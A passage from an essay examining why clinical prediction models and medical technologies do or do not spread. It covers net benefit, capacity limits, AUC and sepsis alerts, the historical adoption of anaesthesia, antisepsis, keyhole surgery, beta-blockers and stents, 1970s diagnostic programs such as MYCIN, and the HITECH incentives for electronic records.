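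How hard the tenfold rule is to meet therefore depends on the measure. If "ten times better" means that better detection helps ten times as many patients, almost no replacement for a decent test could qualify. If it means a tenth of the errors, a tool could qualify and still make little difference to patients. A clinician who ignores a five-point rise in sensitivity may be sensibly judging that the effort is better spent elsewhere.

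The same arithmetic partly supports the friction view, because clicks and interruptions affect whether clinicians see flags and act on them. But removing every click would not free a bed or make a treatment work. The calculation also measures only benefit to patients, and a hospital might adopt a tool for other reasons too.

### Net benefit

A count of the patients who benefit leaves out the harm done to people who were treated needlessly. Net benefit subtracts it:

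Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which acting seems worthwhile. The threshold shows how someone weighs the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. The weight p/(1 − p) is then a quarter, so four needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

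*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a study of 894 women, 434 had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 of them and wrongly flagged 164 women with benign tumours. Each false positive offsets a ninth of a true positive at this threshold, so the net benefit is 0.44 per woman.

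The highest possible net benefit is the share of women who have cancer, 0.49, so a perfect model would score only 1.1 times as high as ADNEX. Comparing ADNEX with having no model is more informative. Without a model, every woman could have advanced surgery, which would give a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that policy, ADNEX adds the equivalent of 13 correctly treated cancers among the 894 women, and a perfect model would add 51. By this measure, ADNEX could be improved fourfold but not tenfold.

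A higher AUC does not always raise net benefit, because the AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91. But no woman's estimate would then reach 10%, so surgeons following the model would offer nobody advanced surgery, and the net benefit would fall to zero. Smaller errors of this kind are common. In the study, 23% more women had cancer than ADNEX predicted. A new model can also raise the AUC by ranking patients better in a range where the decision would not change. The guidance concludes that no AUC is high enough to prove a model useful.

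An accurate model can harm patients. Suppose doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will do badly. The patient then does badly, and the prediction looks correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe such harmful self-fulfilling prophecies and show that models can still rank patients well after deployment while making their outcomes worse.

### When staff can't act on every flag

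The usual net benefit formula assumes that clinicians act on every patient a model flags. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) adjusts the formula for limited resources and calls the result realised net benefit. If an intensive care unit has three free beds, a model that correctly identifies five patients who need one can help only three of them. The hospital could recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but false positives would then do more harm.

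*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) studied the same problem at Stanford Hospital. The model predicted which patients would die within a year, so that doctors could offer them advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment they would want. It had an AUC of 0.86 measured against an experienced nurse's review of 178 patients. The general medicine service admitted an average of 9.4 patients a day, and judging by the nurse's review, two or three of them were suitable for the conversation. The researchers ran simulations that varied how many conversations staff could hold each day and how long each took to complete, because some patients went home before theirs was completed.

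Limited staff time and early discharge both cut the benefit substantially. The best remedy was to let outpatient clinics follow up the patients the hospital had missed, which was likely to help more than adding ward staff. Neither involves changing the model. The researchers measured benefit as savings in healthcare costs, using trial data from 2002 and 2003, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

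Timing can also make an accurate prediction useless. *Beyond performance metrics* (Diao, Wedlund and Kvedar, 2021) discusses a simulation of 19,331 surgical patients at a UCLA hospital, 969 of whom later returned unexpectedly. Each day a provider was available, the eight patients with the highest risk scores received an intervention with a 10% chance of preventing their return. Even a perfect model with unlimited staff would therefore have prevented only about 97 readmissions. Some scores depended on the patient's length of stay, so they were not available until the day of discharge, when little time was left to intervene. Under some settings the programme cost more than it saved.

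If capacity is the bottleneck, a hospital might do better to hire staff than to buy a more accurate model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) analyses this choice for public programmes that try to find the people most in need. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population, can screen 20% of it, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation between people. According to the paper's formula, the agency would find about 44% of its target group. It would find about 54% if the model explained 45% of the variation, and about 69% if it kept the original model but screened 40% of the population.

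In their analysis, a small increase in screening generally helps more than an equally small increase in the variation the model explains, except when the model explains almost none or nearly all of it. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern. The comparison leaves out prices, and doubling a hospital's staff could cost far more than a software upgrade. It also assumes that screening someone who doesn't need help is harmless, which is more reasonable for job counselling than for surgery.

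### A less accurate model that finds more patients

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a service with limited capacity in which people don't always follow alerts. An algorithm flags the people with the highest risk scores. Flagged people are more likely to request the service or have a clinician check on them, but some unflagged people do too. When requests exceed capacity, the people served are chosen at random. The aim is to serve as many people as possible who truly need it.

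The paper's main example has 100 people and room to serve 20. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting the service, or 60% if flagged. People's chances of truly needing the service are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly. The last column of the table follows from these assumptions.

| Share flagged | Requests | People served | Served people who truly need it |
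|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging only the top 10% leaves five places empty. Flagging 20% fills every place, but 8 of the 20 places go to people who were not flagged and mostly have lower risk. Flagging 30% does slightly better, because the extra requests from high-risk people take some of the places that unflagged people would have filled. Beyond that, the additional flagged people have lower risk and take places from those with higher risk. The best policy therefore always flags enough people to fill the service, and sometimes flags more.

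The best cut-off also changes with capacity. The service should flag the top 60% if it could take 40 people, but only the top 30% if it could take 10. A hospital that chose one cut-off for its good sensitivity would often be using the wrong one. Perfect prediction doesn't solve the problem either. If the 20 places went to the 20 people at highest risk, 18 would go to people who truly need the service, compared with 14.2 under the best policy in the table.

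Chan and colleagues then used records of 85,160 hospital stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to simulate a sepsis warning system. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients on an eight-hour shift and can check between 10 and 100 of them. The assistant has a 10% chance of checking a patient without an alert and a 60% chance of checking one with an alert. Success means that a patient who needs sepsis treatment starts it during the shift.

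The researchers compared version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which had an AUC of 0.826, with a model they had trained themselves, which had an AUC of 0.806. Each used its own best cut-off. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model led to 13.1% more successes on average, and at most 22.8% more, despite its lower AUC. It was better at finding true cases when the hospital flagged only a small share of patients, as a hospital with few staff should. Epic's model had a higher AUC because it did better at cut-offs that such a hospital would never use.

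The choice of cut-off mattered even more than the choice of model. Common fixed cut-offs produced up to 40% fewer successes than the best one. To make up for a 40% loss, a hospital would need about 67% more staff capacity, whereas changing the cut-off doesn't require retraining the model.

The simulation shows that a higher AUC can lead to worse results under plausible conditions, but not that this happens on real wards. A clinical collaborator supplied the 10% and 60% figures, which were not based on observing physician assistants at work. The 10% figure matters a great deal because, at the best cut-off for the researchers' model, about 19 of the 25 checks requested per shift would be for patients without an alert. If the true rate were much lower, far fewer checks would compete for the assistant's time. The simulation also assumes that staff respond to both models' alerts in the same way,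 although real staff might learn to trust one more than the other. The researchers' model may also have had an advantage because they trained it on the hospitals' own records.

A simulation also can't show whether staff tire of alerts or whether patients live longer. Success here means prompt treatment, which is associated with better outcomes in sepsis but doesn't guarantee them. Diao and colleagues say that simulations in general can guide early decisions but can't replace randomised trials.

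### How rarely studies measure usefulness

Hospitals seldom have even simulated evidence about the tools they are considering. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) reviewed 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and a patient's records. The models' AUC was typically 0.042 higher than that of a model using one kind of data. An estimated 22% of the studies assessed whether the model would improve decisions, and none tested its predictions on patients as they received care. Yet more than four in five claimed that the model could be clinically useful or would improve care.

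Some of the reported gains also came from weak comparisons. When researchers had tested each kind of data separately, the average gain was 0.046, compared with 0.080 when they hadn't. Combining data also adds work, because someone has to order the extra scan or laboratory test and get the result before the decision. Only three of the 177 studies measured that burden or cost.

For over twenty years, heart surgeons have estimated the risk of an operation with scores such as EuroSCORE II. In a British registry of 227,087 patients, machine learning predicted deaths in hospital slightly better, with an AUC of about 0.83 against about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II. The gain in net benefit was modest, and the predicted risks matched the actual death rates no better than those from EuroSCORE II. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons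 still use the old scores and calls this "a reasonable response to an incomplete evidence base." Of six representative studies in the review, two measured net benefit across thresholds and only one tested the model at other hospitals.

Their explanation fits the evidence, but the reviewers didn't ask surgeons why they hadn't switched. Hospital comparisons and payments also depend partly on the old scores, so replacing them would affect much more than conversations with patients. Magouliotis and colleagues add that nobody will use a model, however accurate, if they have to type in many variables by hand.

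Some tests have become common without strong evidence that they are useful. Oncotype DX is a 21-gene test that helps doctors decide whether a woman with breast cancer needs chemotherapy as well as hormone treatment. Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel (2019), in *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy*, described it as one of the best-known prediction-based rules in medicine, yet no trial had directly shown that using it gave better results than standard care. It may have succeeded because doctors can use its result to make a specific treatment decision, whereas many risk scores leave them to work out what to do next.

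### When a small gain is worth having

A small gain in accuracy can matter a great deal when a tool covers a large population and the steps after it flags a patient already work well. In an article from Stanford, Nigam Shah, a co-author of the Stanford study of advance care planning, gave the example of the equation doctors use to estimate a person's risk of heart disease. Most healthcare organisations have a standard policy on the level of risk at which to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, and the drugs are widely available and benefit most people. Breast screening, the subject of a large Swedish trial of AI, has a similar advantage because programmes already have a routine for following up suspicious scans.

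Suppose a health service uses such an equation for a million adults, and a slightly better version moves 20,000 people above the treatment threshold and another 20,000 below it. The number of prescriptions stays the same, but the people who newly qualify have a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, compared with 7% for those who no longer qualify. If 60% of people take the drug and it cuts their risk by a quarter, the new equation prevents 150 more heart attacks and strokes over the decade. These figures are invented, but they show how a small gain in AUC could justify a software update.

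A doctor with 2,000 of these patients would see 0.3 fewer heart attacks and strokes in ten years, which is too small a difference to notice. Gains this small are therefore more likely to spread because a guideline committee or software vendor updates the equation for everyone than because individual doctors choose the better one.

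## The historical record of medical technologies

Doctors have replaced many of their methods since the 1840s. Reasonable figures exist for some of these changes on how much better the new method was, how much work it required and how fast it spread. If the popular claim were right, every method that spread quickly would have been either about ten times better than the old one or almost effortless to use.

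| Technology | Improvement | What clinicians had to change | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, 1846 | Ended the pain of surgery | Learn to give ether safely; later, add a second doctor | Nearly every British and American hospital within 7 years |
| Antisepsis, 1867 | Deaths after amputation fell from 46% to 15% in one surgeon's wards | Disinfect hands, instruments and wounds at every step | About a generation |
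| Angioplasty, 1978 | Cheaper and less traumatic than bypass, but at first less effective in severe disease | Learn a new procedure | Began to replace bypass in the 1990s |
| Beta-blockers after a heart attack, early 1980s | Deaths fell from 9.8% to 7.2% | Write one more prescription | 47% of older American patients in 1994–95 |
| MRI, early 1980s | Better pictures of soft tissue | Buy and house an expensive scanner | 6.4 million American scans in 1991 |
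| Keyhole gallbladder surgery, late 1980s | Recovery in about 12 days instead of 20 | Relearn the operation | 80% of American gallbladder removals by 1992 |
| Coronary stents, mid-1990s | Re-narrowing of arteries fell from 32% to 22% in one trial | Add a step to angioplasty | From 1% to 71% of New York angioplasty patients in 4 years |

### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a man having a tumour cut from his jaw at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) recounts that surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and surgeons in most regions of the world by the following June. Joseph Lister's antiseptic method, which used carbolic acid to kill germs in wounds, spread much more slowly. Lister published his results in 1867, but two decades later surgeons at Massachusetts General still washed their hands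 perfunctorily and operated in coats stiff with old blood.

Antisepsis was a large improvement, but closer to threefold than tenfold. *The Present Position of Antiseptic Surgery* (1891) gives Lister's death rate as 45.7% before the method and 15% in the three years after. It describes these as figures for all operations, but they match Lister's record for amputations, which was 16 deaths in 35 cases before and 6 in 40 after. That record covers 75 patients and has no comparison group treated in the same years.

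Gawande thinks anaesthesia was no easier to use than antisepsis, contrary to what the friction view would predict. Ether was hard to obtain, inhalers needed constant adjustment, and a wrong dose of chloroform, the main alternative, could kill. Surgeons put up with these difficulties and eventually created a new medical specialty to handle them. Gawande points to two other differences. Pain was visible and immediate, while infection appeared days later and had an invisible cause. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's own work calmer, whereas carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands.

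*Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery* (Worboys, 2013) argues that Lister's critics had good reasons for doubt, given what surgeons knew at the time. Lister kept changing his method, and critics inferred that the earlier versions were defective. Thomas Nunneley, a surgeon in Leeds, reported that colleagues had tried the method and given it up because it didn't work. But another Leeds surgeon wrote to Lister that confidence there was as high as ever and that failures came from not following the rules. Many surgeons used only the parts they liked, so antisepsis has no clear date of adoption. Lister also assumed that detailed case histories would persuade surgeons better than statistics, so many of them never saw the statistical comparison that makes their slowness look foolish today.

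Uptake also differed between countries. In 1875 few English surgeons followed the antiseptic method thoroughly, while surgeons in Germany were enthusiastic and those in France lukewarm, according to *Early Medical Teaching in Bristol*. *Lord Lister*, a 1918 memoir, says that knowing the method counted against students in London examinations. Carbolic acid burned surgeons' hands just as badly in Germany as in England, so the effort of using it can't explain why Germans adopted the method sooner.

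The effect of antisepsis is also hard to separate from other changes. *The Greatest of the Victorians*, another early account of Lister, reports that hospital infections were worse in the 1860s than in the 1840s and links the increase to chloroform. If that is right, the success of anaesthesia worsened the problem that antisepsis addressed, and infections were unusually bad when Lister began.

### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

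In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through several small cuts with a camera and long instruments. The German surgeon Erich Mühe removed a gallbladder this way in 1985, and by 1992 American surgeons were using the technique for 80% of gallbladder removals. Anwar and Pappas (2026), in *A History of Cholecystectomy*, call the speed of this change unprecedented in surgery. A national survey, *Diffusion of laparoscopic cholecystectomy among general surgeons in the United States* (1995), found that 81% of surgeons had adopted the technique by early 1992, three years after it was introduced in the country.

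Keyhole gallbladder surgery helped patients, but it was not ten times better than open surgery. In a small Canadian randomised trial that Barkun and colleagues published in 1992, patients took about 12 days to recover after keyhole surgery and about 20 after an open operation through a small incision. Keyhole patients stayed in hospital for three days instead of four. Keyhole operations also took longer. The rate of bile duct injury, a serious complication, rose from under 0.2% to between 0.5% and 1.5%, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*.

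It was not easy to use either. Surgeons had to work from a flat image that showed familiar anatomy from a new angle, and they could not feel the tissue. Most took a course of one to three days and then operated without supervision. The New York State health department eventually had to send hospitals guidance on training requirements.

Keyhole gallbladder surgery is therefore a strong counterexample to the popular claim, because it was a modest improvement that took real effort to adopt and still became standard within a few years. Anwar and Pappas attribute its rapid adoption largely to patient demand and money. Newspapers and hospitals publicised the operation, patients asked for it by name, and gallbladder removal was the most common operation general surgeons did. A surgeon who didn't learn the technique risked losing referrals. Surgeons mostly cited clinical advantages and a wish to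 keep up with the state of the art, although the first randomised trial to favour the technique appeared only after most of them had switched. By then trials were hard to run, because patients didn't want to be assigned to the old operation.

The reduction in pain and scarring may have felt enormous to patients, but using it to defend the tenfold rule means choosing the measure after the fact. The benefit to patients also doesn't explain why surgeons would accept the work of retraining, unless patients could switch to another surgeon.

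The same kind of surgery spread much more slowly in other settings. In England, the share of planned bowel removals done by keyhole surgery rose from zero in 2000 to 53% in 2014. *The importance of surgeons and their peers in adoption and diffusion* attributes nearly half of the variation in its use to differences between surgeons, and finds that surgeons with more colleagues who used the technique adopted it earlier. In Brazil, public hospitals run by non-profit organisations took up keyhole gallbladder surgery at about twice the rate of others, according to *Social health organizations and their role in the diffusion of minimally invasive* surgery. These comparisons aren't experiments, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways, but how fast a technique spreads evidently doesn't depend only on its qualities.

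### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

In the early 1980s, a large American trial tested beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload, in people who had survived a heart attack. It ended nine months early because the benefit was so clear. The National Quality Forum's *Good measures improve clinical care* reports that 7.2% of the treated patients died, compared with 9.8% of the others, or one fewer death for about every 38 patients treated. The drugs cost pennies a dose, and using them meant writing one more prescription for a patient who usually left hospital with several.

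Beta-blockers took very little effort to use, but that wasn't enough to make them routine within a few years. *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care* (Skinner and Staiger, 2015) examined records of heart attack patients over 65 from about 3,000 American hospitals. In 1994–95, more than a decade after the trial, 47% of patients received a beta-blocker. The figure was 66% in the fifth of hospitals that were quickest to adopt effective heart treatments and 31% in the slowest fifth. Some patients had medical reasons not to take the drug, so the right figure was below 100%, but such patients can't account for a twofold difference between hospitals.

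Skinner and Staiger describe the spread with a simple equation. If m is the share of suitable patients who get a treatment and p is a hospital's diffusion rate, then

m this year = m last year + p × (1 − m last year)

If a hospital closes a fraction p of the gap between its current practice and full use each year, it would reach 65% use after ten years with a p of 10%, and 40% with a p of 5%. When new treatments keep arriving at a steady pace, the hospital stays (1 − p)/p years behind the best possible practice. A small difference in p therefore has a large effect on the delay, which is 9 years at 10% and 19 years at 5%.

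Patients at the quickest hospitals were 2.7 percentage points more likely to survive a year than patients at the slowest. The drugs may not account for the whole gap, since 45% of patients at the quickest hospitals were in major teaching hospitals, compared with 6% at the slowest, and teaching hospitals may have been better in other ways. But Skinner and Staiger also used clinical trial results to estimate how large a gap the differences in treatment would produce. They got 3.9 points, so the treatments could plausibly explain all of it.

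The same hospitals took up another heart treatment far faster. In April 2003, the FDA approved drug-eluting stents, small mesh tubes coated to keep an artery from narrowing again. Over 2003 and 2004, hospitals that placed stents used the new kind in 59% of cases, and even the group that had been slowest with beta-blockers used it in 52%. A cardiologist already placing a stent only had to pick a different one, but choosing a pill is hardly more work, so effort doesn't explain the difference. Skinner and Staiger suspect the cause was barriers to knowledge about which treatments work. Marketing probably mattered too, because companies use sales forces to promote expensive new stents but not cheap old drugs.

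Doctors were also slow to give up a treatment that had lost specialists' support. By the late 1980s, specialists agreed that routine use of lidocaine, a drug meant to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, might increase deaths after a heart attack. In 1994–95, 20% of heart attack patients still received it.

Beta-blocker use eventually became nearly universal. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which grades American health plans, began tracking it in 1996. By 2006, 98% of privately insured heart attack survivors left hospital with a prescription, as MDedge reported, and the committee retired the measure. These patients were younger than the earlier sample, and use was already rising before 1996, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the tracking contributed.

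Beta-blockers then turned out to be less useful than expected, at least for patients treated today. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) pooled five randomised trials of 17,801 heart attack survivors whose hearts still pumped normally. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of those assigned a beta-blocker died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those who weren't. One investigator explained in the American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research* (2025) that the old trials came before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries and prescribed statins. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, says the drugs still help patients whose hearts pump less well, but wants guidelines to stop recommending them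 to everyone else.

The doctors who were slow in 1990 were still wrong, because their patients didn't have the later treatments. But how much a treatment helps depends on the other care patients receive, which changes over time. Caution can also be sensible when the evidence for a treatment is thin. Cognition and Culture's *The spread of medical innovations* makes this point in reply to Gawande, citing a review by Prasad and colleagues (2013) of ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 contradicted it.

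### Were MRI and angioplasty ten times better?

Gourville offers MRI and angioplasty as two of the best examples of tenfold improvement, but neither is ten times better on any obvious measure. MRI is better for a torn knee ligament, but an X-ray shows almost nothing of the injury, so a ratio between the two is meaningless. For a broken wrist, an X-ray is faster, far cheaper and usually sufficient. According to *The Diffusion of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Scanners* (2009), hospitals deciding whether to buy MRI judged it by their experience with CT, which was already producing cross-sectional images. Plain X-rays weren't their point of comparison.

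MRI spread quickly at first among large centres. In *The diffusion of MRI*, Hillman and Schwartz counted 151 machines at 134 sites in the United States at the end of 1984. By 1991 Americans were having about 6.4 million scans a year, 18% more than the year before, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. A survey from around that time found that 39% of mid-sized hospitals had a permanently installed scanner, while only 7% of small hospitals owned or leased one.

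Money influenced where hospitals adopted MRI scanners. *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Baker, 2000) found that hospitals acquired MRI more slowly between 1983 and 1993 in areas where health maintenance organisations, insurers that tightly control spending, had a larger market share, even though the machine was equally good in all these areas.

Angioplasty, which Gourville credits with a tenfold advantage, fits the tenfold story even less well. American doctors first performed it in 1978. It needed only a small incision and cost less than bypass surgery, but arteries often narrowed again, and doctors considered it less effective for severe disease. Cutler and Huckman (2002), in *Technological Development and Medical Productivity*, traced both procedures in New York State from 1982 to 2000. Both became more common during the 1980s, because angioplasty mostly went to patients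 with milder disease who would otherwise have had only drugs. Angioplasty began to replace bypass surgery in the 1990s, but the yearly number of bypass operations in the state kept rising until 1997, nearly twenty years after the first American angioplasty.

By then angioplasty had improved. Doctors had become more skilled with practice, and from the mid-1990s they could prop the artery open with a stent. The share of New York angioplasty patients who received one rose from 1% in 1993 to 29% in 1995 and 71% in 1997. The benefit was moderate. In two randomised trials published in 1994, BENESTENT and STRESS, stents cut the share of arteries that narrowed again from 32% to 22% and from 42% to 32% respectively. For a doctor already threading a balloon into the artery, the stent was a small addition. Its rapid spread supports the part of the claim about ease of use, and shows that a technology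 doesn't need a large benefit to spread when it requires little change.

Any judgement of angioplasty's original advantage over bypass is unreliable, because the procedure improved as doctors used it. When Gourville compared the two in 2006, angioplasty had already been in use for two decades, so the advantage that was supposed to explain its adoption was partly a result of that adoption.

### Where the 17-year lag comes from

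People who write about slow change in medicine often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. The figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), which adds up estimates for each stage between a finished study and routine care. Journals took about 0.5 years to accept a paper and 0.6 to publish it, databases took 0.3 to index it, and reviews and textbooks took 6 to 13 years to include it. Putting the result into practice took another 9.3 years. The total is between 16.7 and 23.7 years, so the 17-year figure is the low end of the range, rounded up.

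The longest single estimate, 9.3 years, is also the weakest. Balas and Boren took nine established procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta-blockers after a heart attack, and compared how widely doctors used each one with the date of its landmark trial. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure reaches half of eligible patients in 15.6 years. They subtracted 6.3 years for the time findings take to pass through the literature, leaving 9.3 years. The estimate therefore defines "reaching practice" as reaching half of eligible patients, and it assumes that use grows in a straight line.

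A related figure, that only 14% of research benefits patients, comes from multiplying the shares of studies that remain after each stage. If 18% of studies drop out before submission, 46% of the rest at the journals, 35% of those left for "lack of numbers" and half of the remainder because of inconsistent indexing, 14% remain. Many of the lost studies presumably contained nothing that should have changed treatment.

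*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays. Several found a delay of about 17 years, but they measured it between different starting and finishing points, so their agreement is largely a coincidence. The nine procedures were also mostly preventive measures that health services were struggling to promote. A sample that included keyhole gallbladder surgery and stents would have given a much shorter average, but even that average would have been of little use for predicting how long any particular technology will take.

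### Computers that diagnosed patients in the 1970s

Software that advises on diagnosis and treatment is more than fifty years old. Its early history is the closest parallel to clinical AI, because several programs performed well in tests but hardly any entered routine care.

The surgeon Timothy de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It chose among seven diagnoses, such as appendicitis and a perforated ulcer, by updating probabilities one symptom at a time. Suppose 25 of every 100 patients have appendicitis, and 80% of those 25 have pain on the lower right side, compared with 20% of the other patients. Then 20 patients with appendicitis and 15 without it have that pain, so finding it raises the probability of appendicitis from 25% to 57%. The program repeated this for every symptom and sign the doctor recorded, treating each as independent of the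 rest.

In *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1972), de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues tested a diagnostic program on 304 patients as they arrived at hospital. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. The doctors made about 2.5 times as many errors as the program, a substantial difference but well short of tenfold.

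A 1974 follow-up of 552 patients found that the doctors' own performance improved while the trial was running. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and unnecessary operations dropped sharply. When the trial ended in August 1972, both figures moved back towards their old levels. The hospital had briefly achieved a nearly tenfold improvement in burst appendixes but did not sustain it. The trial had no comparison group for this result and the numbers were small, so this probably overstates the true effect. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a large enough improvement guarantees adoption.

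A much larger later study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), compared care before and after the program arrived at eight centres, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, the share of appendixes that burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and deaths fell by 22%. Doctors used the program in three quarters of possible cases. But the program came with a standard form on which they had to record specific symptoms and signs. A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the computer's advice from that of examining every patient carefully, and the improvement in the Leeds doctors suggests that the form and the feedback mattered a good deal.

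At Stanford, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial selection by a computer*, tested it on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated treatment plans from MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease experts and several others, without knowing which came from the computer. They rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, and the Stanford experts' plans between 42.5% and 62.5% of the time. MYCIN's lead over the best expert was two ratings out of 80, and the specialists often disagreed, which shows how uncertain the right answer was. The study didn't measure whether patients did better.

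INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was more ambitious, covering about 500 diseases in general internal medicine, but less successful. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested it on 19 difficult published cases containing 43 confirmed diagnoses. It identified 25, the doctors who had treated the patients identified 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for publication identified 35. Its developers concluded that it wasn't reliable enough for clinical use, which is sufficient to explain why hospitals didn't adopt it, regardless of how hard it was to use.

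Typing is a large part of why MYCIN and the Leeds program were not widely adopted. Hospitals had no electronic records for a program to read, so someone had to enter each patient's history, examination and test results by hand. A session with MYCIN took around half an hour, sixty times the 30 seconds that Kingsley says is enough to keep an accurate model from being used today. MYCIN also ran on a large shared research computer and covered only a few kinds of infection, so doctors couldn't rely on it for most patients.

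A related program, PUFF, strengthens the case that friction limits adoption. Researchers built it with MYCIN's underlying software to interpret breathing tests at a hospital in San Francisco. As Aikins, Kunz and colleagues described in *PUFF* (1983), it used measurements the laboratory had already made to draft the report a doctor would otherwise have written, and the doctor then checked and signed it. The hospital used PUFF routinely, though the program was no more intelligent than MYCIN. However, PUFF also had an easier job with less at stake, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of friction.

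Typing can't fully explain why the Leeds program fell out of use, because doctors at eight centres used it during the study. However, they had researchers to support and encourage them, which most hospitals would not have had. Ultrasound and CT may have contributed to the program's decline as much as its inconvenience did, because they later let doctors look at the appendix directly, which made estimating its condition from symptoms less valuable.

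Unlike most failures, these programs left good records, because universities built them and academics publish their work. Companies that withdraw a disappointing device rarely publish the reasons. The historical record therefore can't show how often inventions succeed when they offer modest benefits and take a lot of work to use, because it omits most of the failures.

### Statistical against clinical prediction

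In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula for the same outcome, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas usually did as well as the experts or better.

The psychologist William Grove (not Andy Grove, of the tenfold rule) later led a much larger review. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine, psychology and related fields. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Experience didn't close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they had also interviewed the person.

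Clinicians mostly kept using their judgement. An average gain of 10%, with no gain in many studies, was a weak reason to look up a formula, collect its inputs and do the sum by hand for every patient. Doctors also couldn't know in advance whether a given formula was one of the good ones. Their reluctance is sometimes taken as proof of professional vanity, which may well have played a part.

Doctors did accept scoring rules that took almost no effort to use. In 1953 the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar proposed rating newborn babies from 0 to 2 on each of five signs, including heart rate, breathing and colour, and adding up the points. Scoring takes about a minute, needs no equipment and lets staff see at once which babies need help. Delivery rooms around the world still use the score.

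## Natural experiments with payment, mandates and emergencies

Money seems to have influenced how fast keyhole surgery and MRI spread, but other things were changing at the same time, so their history can't show how much the money mattered. Natural experiments are better evidence because a law, a payment or an emergency changes the situation while the technology stays the same.

### Paying hospitals to install electronic records

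American hospitals could buy electronic records long before most of them did. Cost was one obstacle. Order-entry systems, for example, let doctors order drugs and tests by computer. California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* cites a 2003 estimate that such a system would cost an average-sized hospital $7.9 million, plus $1.34 million a year to run.

In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act. From 2011 the government paid hospitals and doctors who installed a certified EHR and met "meaningful use" requirements, such as entering orders electronically. From 2015 Medicare reduced its payments to those who had not. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* puts the incentives for acute care hospitals at $21 billion. That averages about $4.9 million for each of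 the 4,268 eligible hospitals in the main study of the law. This would have covered roughly 60% of the estimated price of an order-entry system, and a complete EHR cost more.

The law excluded some types of hospital, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation ones. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, who study health policy, compared 851 of these with eligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015. The yearly rises in adoption come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

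| | Yearly rise before the incentives | Yearly rise after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |

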